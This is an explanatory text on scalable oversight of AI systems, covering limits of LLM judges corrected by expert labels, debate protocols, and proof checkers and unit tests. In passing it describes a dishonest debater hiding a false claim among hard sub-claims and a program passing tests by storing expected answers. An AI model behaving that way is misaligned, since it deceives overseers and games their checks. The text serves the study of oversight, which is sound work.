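Certificates based on samples need correct labels, which are expensive when only experts can provide them. Developers can combine a few expert labels with many verdicts from a judge, as in the audits that use random human checks to correct a judge's predictions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can help.

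For yes-or-no scores and methods that are correct on average for any judge, the benefit of adding a judge's verdicts depends on their correlation ρ with the true scores. Even with unlimited verdicts, each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. If the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most 1/2. A thousand expert labels are then worth at most 2,000.

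Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of tasks. The following judges all agree with the truth 90 per cent of the time:

| Judge | Most that one expert label can be worth |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1 label |
| Misses half the failures and wrongly flags as many good answers | 1.25 labels |
| Flags every failure and wrongly flags as many good answers | 1.8 labels |

Even the best of the three judges wrongly flags one good answer for every real failure it should count.

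An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Model X answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, while model Y answers the same 80 and 15 others correctly. Marked against the judge's answers, X scores 95 and Y scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. More recent evidence also suggests that bias is the limit. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), two of five judges needed only 25 verdicts to match the human preference on 22 of 23 pairs of systems. The other three failed to match it reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs at any sample size tested.

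Judges can save more when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on savings rises from 2 to 20. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also reports that a cheap judge, once corrected for bias, can find the best candidates at lower cost than a frontier judge.

All these results assume that the expert labels are true. If a judge disagrees with the labels on a share e of cases, and the labels are wrong on a share h, the judge's true error rate can be anywhere from |e − h| to e + h. With h at 10 per cent, a judge that matches every label is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A judge that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would disagree with the labels on 9 to 11 per cent of cases, so it would score much worse than the first judge. Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the estimate of e more precise but does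 not reduce h.

### Debate as a way to ask easier questions

People may be unable to assess a large program but able to check one fact about it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer until they disagree only about such a fact. If each challenge halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce a million-step argument to a single step.

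Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One system writes a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The two systems trace their disagreement to a library, and finally to which version of it runs in production. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

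The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers every simple question correctly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, a judge with ideal debaters needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

The original proof also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard sub-claims so that neither side can find the false one. The prover-estimator protocol addresses this by having the estimator assign a probability to each sub-claim. The prover must then pick a sub-claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the prover loses if neither side can find the flaw.

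This also causes some correct arguments to lose. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 per cent, the whole argument has a probability of only 37 per cent. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments whose conclusion does not depend on such small changes in the probabilities of the steps. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, so its main theorem was wrong until the researchers corrected it.

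Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove the assumption that one debater is honest. Their method applies to computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. If that share is 1 per cent, a false result requires more than 1 per cent of the claimed answers to be false, so checking 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false answer. The verifier also resets the AI system to an earlier state between questions so that the system cannot adapt its answers. In an experiment that used an image classifier as the oracle, rather than a person, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, while computing the largest result directly took 67 million.

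The case for debate is therefore strongest where people judge small questions well and large ones badly. Debate reduces the number of human judgements needed but does not correct errors in them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) allows the oracle's answers to vary randomly. Repeating a question can average out such noise, but it does not help if people consistently prefer a persuasive falsehood.

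### Proof checkers and unit tests

A few tasks, such as writing formal proofs, need no human judgement of each answer. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules. Unlike a reward model, a checker with no bugs guarantees that a policy trained against it cannot gain reward with an invalid proof, however hard it searches.

The checker does not test whether the formal statement expresses what people wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

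Unit tests prove even less, because they check a program only on particular inputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a program can pass a thousand tests by storing the expected answers. Passing tests may also be no evidence that the program is secure or easy to maintain.

Verification tools can have bugs. In the verification competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it is harder to check that none exists, so Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs. Many tools also analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round their results, so a score very close to a limit can end up on the wrong side of it.

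Critics of exact checking point out that nobody can formally state what makes advice wise or an explanation clear. Where a goal can be stated formally, people may have to read only a few lines instead of a proof or program thousands of lines long.
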